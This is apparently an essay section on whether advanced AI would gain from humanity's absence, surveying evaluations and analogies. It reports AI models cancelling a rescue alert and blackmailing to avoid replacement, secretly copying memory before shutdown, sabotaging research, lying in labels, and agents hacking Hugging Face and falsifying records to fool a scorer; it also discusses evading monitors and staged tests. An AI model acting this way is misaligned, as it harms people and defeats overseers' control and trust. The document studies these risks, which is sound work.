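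That protection didn't last once farming became the main use for the land. Canada took over the company's territory in 1870, and between 1871 and 1921 the government made a series of treaties under which it claimed most of the land for settlement and other uses. Indigenous people were still as good at trapping as before, but the new arrivals wanted the land that the fur trade had left in Indigenous hands.

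Needing people's work did not always protect them either. Spanish colonists on Hispaniola forced the Taíno to mine gold, and disease, violence and overwork killed most of them within a few decades. The colonists then brought in enslaved Africans to do the work, so destroying the population they had depended on did not stop them.

These encounters differ from a future with AI in important ways. Disease did much of the killing, often before colonists had decided on any policy. Both sides were human and could use the same food and farmland, while an AI would mainly want energy, materials and places to put machines. Colonists belonged to rival empires, and Native nations often protected themselves for decades by playing one against another. People might do the same with rival AI systems, if those systems had enough reason to compete for human help. The cases closest to AI are those where the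 stronger side traded with the weaker side but also wanted its land, because trade then protected the weaker side only if its goods were worth more to the stronger side than what it could gain by taking everything.

### When the survivor loses

Three features separate most of the cases in which the survivor lost from those in which it gained.

| What the survivor lost | Ready substitute? | Wanted the same resources? | Was it a threat? | Result for the survivor |
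|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants: their pollinators | Seldom | No | No | Usually large loss |
| Wolves: geladas (hypothetical) | Poor | Very little | Only if attacked | Loss |
| Fur company: trappers (hypothetical) | Poor | Very little | Sometimes | Loss |
| Farmers: all their horses in 1920 (hypothetical) | Too few tractors | Yes | No | Large loss |
| Farmers: most of their horses by 1960 | Yes | Yes | No | Gain |
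| Small barnacles: large barnacles | None needed | Yes | Yes | Gain |
| Settlers: their Native neighbours | Yes | Yes | Often | Gain in land |

Losing a partner is most likely to hurt the survivor if it has no substitute for the partner, if the two need different resources, and if the partner is little threat. The lack of a substitute seems to matter most. Farmers and horses competed for land in 1920 as much as they ever would, but suddenly losing the horses would still have been a disaster because farmers had too few tractors. Once a substitute exists, a survivor that competed with its partner for resources can gain from the loss even if the partner never threatened anyone, as farmers did when tractors replaced horses.

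These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often losing a partner is harmful. They are more useful for comparing the same pair at different times. AI systems now are in roughly the position of farmers in 1920, with too few machines to replace the partner that keeps them running. Two of the three features are already less favourable for people than they were for the geladas or the fur trappers, because people use energy and materials that an AI could use and can switch it off. The lack of a substitute is therefore the main thing that would make losing us harmful to an AI, and the horses lost that protection within about forty years.

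## How current AI models act when their aims conflict with people's

Today's AI systems would not gain from the absence of people, because most of these systems would stop working within days. Testing them therefore can't settle whether a more advanced AI would gain. Researchers can, however, put a model in a situation where harming someone would help it and see what it does. This gives some evidence about whether an AI would harm people for its own benefit, but the evidence is indirect because in most such tests the model can harm only one person or company, and other people still supply its electricity.

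### The man in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known tests of this kind. Its researchers tested 16 leading language models from several companies (described in Salib, 2025, *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*). Each model worked as an email agent for an invented company and could read the company's emails, write its own and carry out digital commands. In many versions it also had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and replace it.

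In the most extreme version, Kyle is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic call to the emergency services has to pass through the model, which can cancel false alarms. The researchers explicitly instructed the model not to misuse this power, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*. But if the model cancelled the call, Kyle would die and could not replace the model.

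On average, the models cancelled the alert in about 60 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent and Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that stopping the alert was severe, but that it "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe".

In another version, Kyle is safe but the emails show he is having an affair. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail works only on a living person, so it is closer to controlling people than to removing them.

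The models almost never did harm without a reason. In control versions with no threat of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked company secrets once in a hundred runs. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports a similar result from newer models, which ran the life support of a simulated habitat. No agent shut the system down in 38 full-length episodes in which nobody tried to manipulate it. That rules out only fairly high rates of shutdown. If the chance were 8 per cent in each episode, 38 episodes would still pass without a shutdown about 4 per cent of the time. These agents also had nothing to gain from killing the crew.

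Models sometimes acted harmfully even without a threat to their own existence. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a competitor asked for confidential plans that would advance the model's goal, and the model was told it would not be replaced if it refused. All 16 models leaked the plans at least sometimes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4 per cent of runs, and several others did in 99 or 100 per cent. Some models also blackmailed Kyle when they had been told that their replacement would share their goals. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify this, so it may still have been protecting its goal rather than its existence.

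### When harm is the only way out

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers called the lethal scenario "highly improbable". They had seen nothing like these results in real use. In some versions, they included emails in which colleagues tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, which left the model little choice but to accept replacement or do harm. They also admitted that their prompts put a lot of important information close together. The programmer Simon Willison highlights their comparison with Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on stage early in a play should go off later.

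According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this design makes the models' behaviour hard to interpret. Harm was the only option that preserved their goal, so they may have been solving a puzzle rather than trying to survive. A later experiment, cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), supports this reading. The blackmail rate across ten models fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent when they could refer the problem to an outside channel.

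That is reassuring about ordinary use, where a model usually has someone to complain to. But Salib replies that companies regularly replace their models, and a model can't expect to talk them out of it indefinitely. To judge the risk of extinction, we need to know what an AI would do if harming people were its best option. A test can show that only if it removes the alternatives, and it can't show how often such situations will arise.

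Other researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes records of ordinary programming tasks and adds a reason to stop, such as a manager's order, a scheduled shutdown or a shrinking budget. It warns against precise comparisons between models when rates of disobedience are low.

Disobedience can also have causes other than a wish to continue. In *SysAdmin* (2026), researchers sent models a security alert that contained the correct code and told them to abandon their task. GPT-5.2 sometimes refused and demanded a signed message, which the rules did not mention. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts because it took them for attempts to trick it. A model that won't stop is dangerous whatever its reason, but mistaking a real alert for a trick is no sign that it would prefer its owner gone.

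There is some evidence of a more direct concern with survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes tests by Palisade, a research group, in which models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. A model that cared only about its present task would seem to have no reason to respond this way. But that information might also prompt a model to imitate familiar stories about AIs resisting shutdown.

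### Playing a part

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and a model in one of these tests might be continuing such a story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a large part of the explanation for the blackmail. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so when a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from the human writing it was first trained on.

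Two of their experiments support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. And when they trained an experimental model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about AI behaving well in situations that didn't involve blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

Other tests come close to telling the model what role to play. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (2025) gives the model the opening words of a resentful AI that is about to list its actions against humanity, and the model continues the text. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks models to choose between two courses of action and to give both the thoughts they would show users and "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A model that follows this instruction has to write hidden thoughts even if it has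 none.

AI models sometimes show survival-like behaviour without being told to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested this by placing models in a simulated world where they needed energy to stay alive. All of them behaved as if survival mattered, though some gave up resources to help the group. The study attributes this to habits of reasoning in human writing.

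If a model cancels a rescue because it is playing a villain, the person still dies, so role-play doesn't excuse a system with real powers. But knowing whether a model is role-playing helps us predict what it will do. If the behaviour comes from a story, different stories may change it, as they did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. If it comes from a goal the model pursues across many situations, changing the story should matter much less. Current results fit role-play better, but they come from models that can't yet plan far ahead for a life without people.

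### Newer models and familiar tests

Newer models do much better on the original blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies and got mostly refusals. It concludes that a real test will need harder, less well-known scenarios.

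A perfect score is less informative if developers have trained the model on similar scenarios. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that had this kind of training, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

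They had more success training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a wider range of tests. Because these conversations were so different from the test, the improvement is better evidence of a real change than a high score after training on similar examples.

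Models may also behave well because they realise they are being tested. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it suspected a test. Salib argues that this makes the results more worrying, because models may act worse in real life than in the laboratory. But the comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model behave better, because a model already inclined to refuse might be more likely to notice that the story was odd.

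In a later experiment, researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents awareness of being in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* as a reason for caution about their own tests. The intervention may also have disturbed something else, but the result suggests that the model's good conduct depended at least partly on recognising the test.

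Models vary widely in how often they voice such suspicions. In the life-support simulation, words associated with a simulation appeared in GPT-6 Astra's early reasoning in 3 per cent of the episodes with recorded reasoning, and in Grok 4.7's in 75 per cent. Counting these words is a crude measure, because a model can mention a simulation without doubting that its task is real, and some doubts may go unstated.

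### Disobedience on behalf of others

Lynch and colleagues searched for new kinds of failure in 14 recent models. They found models that secretly sabotaged research, helped a user conceal fraud, falsely labeled other models' conduct, and encouraged an employee to disclose confidential information. None of these cases involved killing anyone, and the models often seemed to be acting for someone else's benefit.

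In the sabotage scenario, a research team plans to remove part of another model's ability to object to its treatment. The AI agent running the experiment has already complained, and the team leader has overruled it. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Other models interfered too, but almost always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs. Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini suspected one most often, and it sabotaged the work slightly more often in the runs where it said so.

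The labelling experiment gives clearer evidence of motive. Claude models had to say whether another model had obeyed its operator, when it had refused on moral grounds, in some cases over the surveillance of citizens. When told that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false label in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the prompt reversed the effect of the labels, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same both times, so the expected consequences must have influenced the model's answer. When it could decline to label, it lied in only 4.4 per cent of cases.

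Many people would sympathise with a model that didn't want to make surveillance easier, but a model that overrides people whenever it is sure it is right may also do so when it is wrong. This behaviour is some evidence that models will act against their instructions for something they appear to value. It is not evidence of hostility to people, since some of the refusals the models tried to protect were for people's benefit.

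In the case closest to self-preservation, a user told Gemini, acting as an agent, to shut down. It first copied its memory files to a public website, with a visible request for others to copy them. When the user told it to remove the files, it took down the request but made a secret copy. This was again a simulation, and Lynch and colleagues warn that they looked for striking failures and tried only 20 runs per model. Their figures show that such behaviour can recur, but not how common it is in ordinary use or which company's models are safest.

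### Whose life a model would choose

Another way to study a model's aims is to ask it to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible events and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. They assumed that the value of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

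Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, the largest models named their highest-valued outcome more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems that may guide what they do.

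To compare quantities, researchers fitted the value a model places on N units of something to the formula a × ln(N) + b, which makes each further unit worth less. If a is 1 for two goods but their values of b differ by 2.3, one unit of the better good is worth about ten of the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

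The paper's introduction describes this as AI valuing its own existence above human wellbeing, but the experiment compared amounts of wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a medical measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. It is unclear what such a year would be for a language model. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o whether it would let someone die so that it could continue. Even taken at face value, the result concerns some individuals and doesn't show whether the model would prefer a world without humans.

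More capable models also tended to disfavour outcomes that would give an AI power through force, though there were exceptions. They were more opposed to future changes in their own values too, but Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. If this opposition persisted in much more powerful systems, it would give them one reason to prevent people from retraining them.

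Critics doubt that these answers reveal firm preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant the lives were equally valuable. GPT-4o chose the midpoint, but when the researchers removed it, the ranking of countries came back. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two things were equal or that it depended. The share of stated preferences that became neutral ranged from 48 to 100 per cent across the models.

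Random answers would not become more consistent as models grew, as Mazeika and colleagues can reply, but consistency doesn't show that a preference is strong. Someone who settled every tie alphabetically would never contradict themselves, even though they wouldn't care about the alphabet. A forced choice can make an equally trivial habit look like a firm ranking of human lives.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models by offering them outcomes they had ranked highly and checking whether they worked harder. The models didn't, although urging them to make an effort improved their work. A model's preference for its own wellbeing in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that it would act to protect itself. The server-room test is better evidence because the model had to act, though only in a simulation.

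None of these studies asks a model whether it would prefer a world without people. The most direct question about human survival is in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These are forecasts, and a model can predict a disaster without wanting it. The close agreement also means less than it seems to, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

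### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to exploit software flaws when hundreds of them broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Its investigators included Cotra and Greenblatt, whose estimates of self-sufficiency and takeover deaths appear in earlier sections. They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

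Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to pass their test by fooling the automatic scorer. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. They thought information held by Hugging Face might show them how the scorer worked. METR concludes that learning this, more than finding the answers, was their main motive.

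The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack exceeded their authority, lay outside their task and was unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. They also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, although a false record could mislead both.

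This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would provide that AI agents will harm outsiders to achieve an assigned goal. It fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since agents with narrow tasks sought access and information that nobody had given them. But it is poor evidence of a drive to survive, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some ended their own runs in the process.

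The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that people had set, using computers that people kept running, so a world without people would not have helped them. Hugging Face mattered to them because it might hold information about that test. They posed the kind of danger Rendall and colleagues describe, in which an AI does harm while pursuing another goal.

Other agents have acted against people's wishes. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Neither the cases described here nor The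 Decoder's summary of the 44 incidents shows an AI trying to remove humanity.

We can't tell from the Hugging Face investigation how far the agents would have gone. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The investigators had to rely on AI to analyse most of the records and could not run the main model involved. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models and study their training data after serious incidents.

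## What this means for alignment

People could protect themselves from an AI strong enough to remove them by making their survival useful to it, or by making it value their survival for its own sake. Suppose the AI would gain 10 by removing people but lose their services, which are worth S to it. Suppose it also places a value V on their survival, apart from anything they do. It does better by keeping them as long as S + V is more than 10.

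| | S | V | S + V | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people, doesn't value them | 30 | 0 | 30 | Keep them |
| Needs people and values them | 30 | 12 | 42 | Keep them |
| Machines do the work, doesn't value people | 1 | 0 | 1 | Remove them |
| Machines do the work, values people | 1 | 12 | 13 | Keep them |

As long as an AI needs people, their usefulness gives it enough reason to keep them around, even if nobody knows how to give an AI good values. But once machines can do the work people do, an AI that doesn't value people is better off without them, even though its goals haven't changed.

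An AI that values people enough keeps them whether or not it would be better off without them. Further training might change those values, or the AI might care about something that merely resembles people, as Soares expects. But unlike a need for human labor, the values don't end when someone builds a better robot.

The difficulty is finding out what an AI values. As long as people's services are worth 30 to it, it has reason to keep people whether V is 0 or 12, so we can learn very little about V from how it treats them now.

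### What good behaviour proves

Suppose an aligned AI would cooperate with people on 99 per cent of occasions, and a misaligned AI that depends on them would cooperate on 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of alignment by

chance of the observation if the AI is aligned ÷ chance of it if the AI is misaligned

If an aligned AI would cooperate with probability 0.99 and a misaligned one with probability 0.95, seeing one act of cooperation multiplies the odds of alignment by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. That should raise an estimated 50 per cent chance of alignment to about 51 per cent.

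A long record of cooperation may not show that an AI is aligned, because a misaligned AI probably wouldn't betray people at random. If it was waiting for an occasion when betrayal would succeed, and none had come up, it would have cooperated every time. A hundred acts of cooperation would raise the chance of alignment to 98 per cent if they were independent, but in this case they would be no evidence of alignment. A single betrayal would be more informative, because it would multiply the odds of misalignment by five (0.05 ÷ 0.01), but a misaligned AI has reason to put it off until people can no longer respond.

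Better evidence comes from situations in which aligned and misaligned systems would act differently. The figures in this table are invented.

| Observation | Chance if aligned | Chance if misaligned | Odds of alignment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates while it needs people | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
| Cooperates when it believes it no longer needs them | 99% | 20% | 4.95 |
| Cooperates in a staged version that a misaligned AI usually recognises | 99% | 84% | 1.18 |
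| Refuses payment for admitting it is misaligned | 99% | 70% | 1.41 |
| Accepts payment for admitting it is misaligned | 1% | 30% | 0.03 |

Researchers would get a factor of 4.95 only if the AI believed that people were no use to it, that harming them would help it and that nobody could stop it. They can't safely make all of this true, so they have to stage it. If a misaligned AI recognised the staging in four out of five tests and behaved well in those, it would cooperate in 84 per cent of tests overall (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the factor would fall to 1.18. This is already a practical problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being in a test.

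Researchers can also change the AI's incentives and leave everything else the same, as they did in the labelling experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. In a similar experiment, they could tell an AI in some runs that it needed people and in others that it didn't. If it treated people worse when it thought it didn't need them, its good behaviour must have depended partly on need.

Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Developers who want to know what an AI values therefore have to keep some tests out of its training. Reading an AI's goals from its internal workings would be better still, since the AI couldn't fake the result just by behaving well,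 but researchers can't yet do this reliably.

### Keeping people essential

Since nobody can verify an AI's values, one possible safeguard is to keep it dependent on people. Engineers could design power stations and chip plants where only human staff can carry out certain repairs, or data centres that won't start without a digital key held by a person. An AI that killed everyone would then lose its electricity, chips or computers.

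A company that keeps human staff has to pay their wages and absorb their delays and mistakes. Suppose two otherwise identical companies reinvest everything they earn, but human staff leave one with 5 per cent less computing capacity each year than it would otherwise have had. After ten years, it has only 60 per cent as much as its fully automated rival. A law could impose the same burden on every company in a country, but companies abroad would still have the advantage, so the rule would probably need a treaty.

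The work must also be hard to replace in practice. If the law merely required a person to sign off on each new data centre, an AI might forge or extort the signature.

Forcing an AI to stay dependent on people brings further risks. A key that makes people necessary to an AI also lets them shut it down, so the AI has more to lose without people but also more to fear from them. This would give it a strong reason to copy the key or build a substitute in secret. If it succeeded, people would lose their protection without knowing it.

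If only a few hundred technicians could keep the world's AI running, they, or a government or company that controlled them, could use that enormous power against everyone else. If people had come to rely on AI for food and medicine, a pandemic that kept the technicians at home could also stop the AI just when people needed it most. And if AI systems turned out to have welfare of their own, deliberately keeping them helpless might wrong them.

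### Paying for good conduct

People could also reward helpful systems with computing power or repairs, as they do in Lo and Zhao's model. People wouldn't have to be irreplaceable to do this. However, a misaligned AI would gain just as much by seeming to help as by actually helping.

Finding out which systems really help costs money, so companies that skip this work can charge less than those that do it. A government could tax all AI companies to fund independent evaluators, but companies might move to countries without the tax.

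Rewards also work only while people control something that AI systems want. Lo and Zhao therefore argue that people should set up careful evaluation and rewards while they can still influence which systems spread. They note that Farmer and Belin similarly argued in 1991 that artificial life might evolve beyond human control and that people should shape it early.

### Deals with an AI nobody trusts

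People often make contracts with strangers whose values they don't share. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing AI agents the same way, with legally enforceable contracts that don't depend on the agents' benevolence. Like the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, such contracts would give people much less protection from an AI that could ignore the courts.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) aims for commitments that AI agents cannot break. The contracts rely on mathematical proofs and on a controlled service called an Airlock, which limits the resources and operations an agent can use. Writing the contracts and finding the proofs would take money and effort, and each guarantee would still rest on assumptions that the proof doesn't cover. The paper also acknowledges that credible commitments can make an AI's threats more credible and support harmful coordination.

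Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests bargaining with AI systems that are secretly working against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Developers would offer such a system something in return for revealing its misalignment and cooperating, which could help them stop more dangerous systems later. The proposal opens with a scenario set in March 2028, in which an AI company has automated software engineering and is preparing its next model, but its safety team has no idea whether the current one is scheming.

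Buck (2025), one of the proposal's authors, says in a short summary, *Linkpost*, that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal. Suppose a takeover would be worth 1,000 to an AI, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 10. If the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people will keep their word, a payment of 20 is worth 12, so it should accept. If its chance of success rises to 5 per cent, an attempt is worth 50, and people would have to offer more than 83.

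An AI with limited wants would be much easier to satisfy. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a deal with such systems would take a tiny fraction of future resources. If a billionth of all resources would give an AI 90 per cent of what it wanted, it should prefer a promise of that billionth to a 50 per cent chance of getting everything, provided it was at least 56 per cent sure that people would keep the promise.

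When people offer an AI a deal, its trust in them matters as much as the size of the payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can complete soon and the AI can check, rather than long-term promises. Quick deals are easier to believe, but they give the AI no reason to behave well after the last payment.

Another comment, under *Making deals with early schemers*, suggests also using an AI's response to an offer as evidence of whether it was scheming. With the invented figures above, acceptance lowers the odds that the AI is aligned about thirtyfold, while refusal raises them by less than half. An aligned AI might also confess falsely if it had a use for the money. The commenter would pay something for an admission and more for compelling evidence.

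A company may lose more from what a confession reveals than from paying for it. If the confession is true, the company may have to withdraw or retrain its model while its rivals keep selling theirs, so a company in a close race has a reason not to ask for a confession.

### Watching for the end of dependence

People could also track how soon AI will be able to do without them. Regulators could count the workers the AI supply chain still needs, as Cotra would like someone to do, and test how long power stations and chip plants can run unattended. If the need for workers fell quickly, governments would have some time to strengthen other safeguards before being useful to AI stopped protecting people.

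Companies would worry about trade secrets because they would have to reveal how their factories worked. A country close to self-sufficient AI might hide its progress to keep its lead. A warning would also achieve nothing unless governments had already agreed how to respond. The obvious response is to leave the last essential jobs to people, but this would be most expensive just when automation was about to pay off. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI can stop helping people long before it is self-sufficient, so governments might need to act while full automation still looked far away.

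### Being needed and living well

How well people live depends on the kind of work others need from them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that most modern states raise money by taxing productive citizens, which gives them a reason to build schools, run fair courts and protect free speech. Silicon Valley companies have similarly done their engineers' laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor.

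An AI's dependence on human workers can give them much more than survival, but only if the work takes skill and initiative and the workers can go elsewhere. An AI that told people what to do through an earpiece would have little reason to educate them or let them criticise it.

Rentier states, which live off resources such as oil or minerals, show what can happen when a government doesn't need most of its citizens' work. They still have to extract and ship the oil, but better schools wouldn't increase oil production. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to put every government and company in this position. They call the result the intelligence curse and think it could be worse than the resource curse, because oil takes people to manage and eventually runs out.

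The record of oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who think rulers provide welfare mainly when they need it to stay in power.

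A ruler who doesn't need people's work may still fear a revolt, but one with loyal machines for soldiers might not. Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and the public has shared in the benefits. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. This suggests that people should secure their share of AI's wealth while governments still need them.

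A common reply is that people will always want some human workers, such as teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may want teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. Their claim is too strong if parents still have savings, shares or votes. But people would then have to rely on these for protection, without the bargaining power that work now gives them.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent. If governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two countries rely on oil, they would have less reason to care whether citizens were productive.

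### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a wider version of this process and argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to serve people.

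The changes could reinforce one another. People who earned less would have less political influence, so governments could more easily favour the companies that had replaced these workers. AI could also produce most of the books, news and entertainment that shaped what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become permanent and might end in extinction, since people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

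The interdependence argument also fails because institutions can stop needing people even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. An AI that served a company perfectly could help it replace its staff, its customers and eventually its human managers.

A critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks AI would be more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who could spend the profits as they liked. The critic asks how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed the starving. These are good questions, and the paper is weakest in explaining how the richest people would lose control. But for someone with no shares and no job, rule by a few owners might not be much better than everyone losing power.

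Another critic doubts that the process could happen if each AI reliably served its user at little extra cost, because people who saw things going badly could ask their AI systems what to do. One of the paper's authors replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or invent cleverer threats. The author isn't sure which, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

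It is also unclear what serving a user means. A third commenter points out that someone may want to avoid trouble or keep a cherished belief. An AI that followed those wishes could be loyal while its user's position got steadily worse. An AI that tried to make its users wiser might prevent this, but it would be changing what they wanted.

Even people who ignored good advice might not lose everything. The discussion quotes Christiano's example in which AI systems start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and people with 99 per cent. If the AI systems spend everything on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of their share, the AI systems end up with about 9 per cent of the influence (1 ÷ (1 + 9.9)). That loss would be serious but limited, provided that people still owned most of the world's resources.

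Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people might organise to stop the process. People also act on what they expect, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

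Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept a steady decline quietly. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so strikes would be most effective early on, when the danger would be easiest to dismiss. Conflict wouldn't necessarily favour ordinary people either, since governments at war might automate faster.

Making each AI obey its owner is therefore not enough to protect people. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI widely, making institutions more democratic, and defending the world against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise control. They want AI to make people more productive in the short term, and in the long term they want everyone to have some control over the AI economy and AI that serves them. The long-term aim could protect people even after their work had lost its value, as long as the law or the AI systems themselves still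 respected that control.

### Making way for a successor

Some people in the AI industry would not mind if humans disappeared. David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, which Landymore describes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. He compares making AI to having children, and asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did something wrong. He thinks it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if they were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be.

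Others go further. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity.

Utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain, offers a more careful argument for this view. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might be nobody left to enjoy the future, whereas an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation with vast numbers of happy digital minds. Someone who cares about total wellbeing, regardless of whose it is, could see this as similar to one generation replacing another. By this reasoning, people who would prefer a smaller human future may simply be favouring their own species.

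An AI that felt nothing could achieve all its goals and leave a galaxy without any wellbeing. Supporters of replacing people with AI would have to show that their successors could feel and that their lives would go well. They can reply that AI lives might as easily be better than ours as worse. Still, we know that human lives can be worth living, and we don't know whether AI lives can be.

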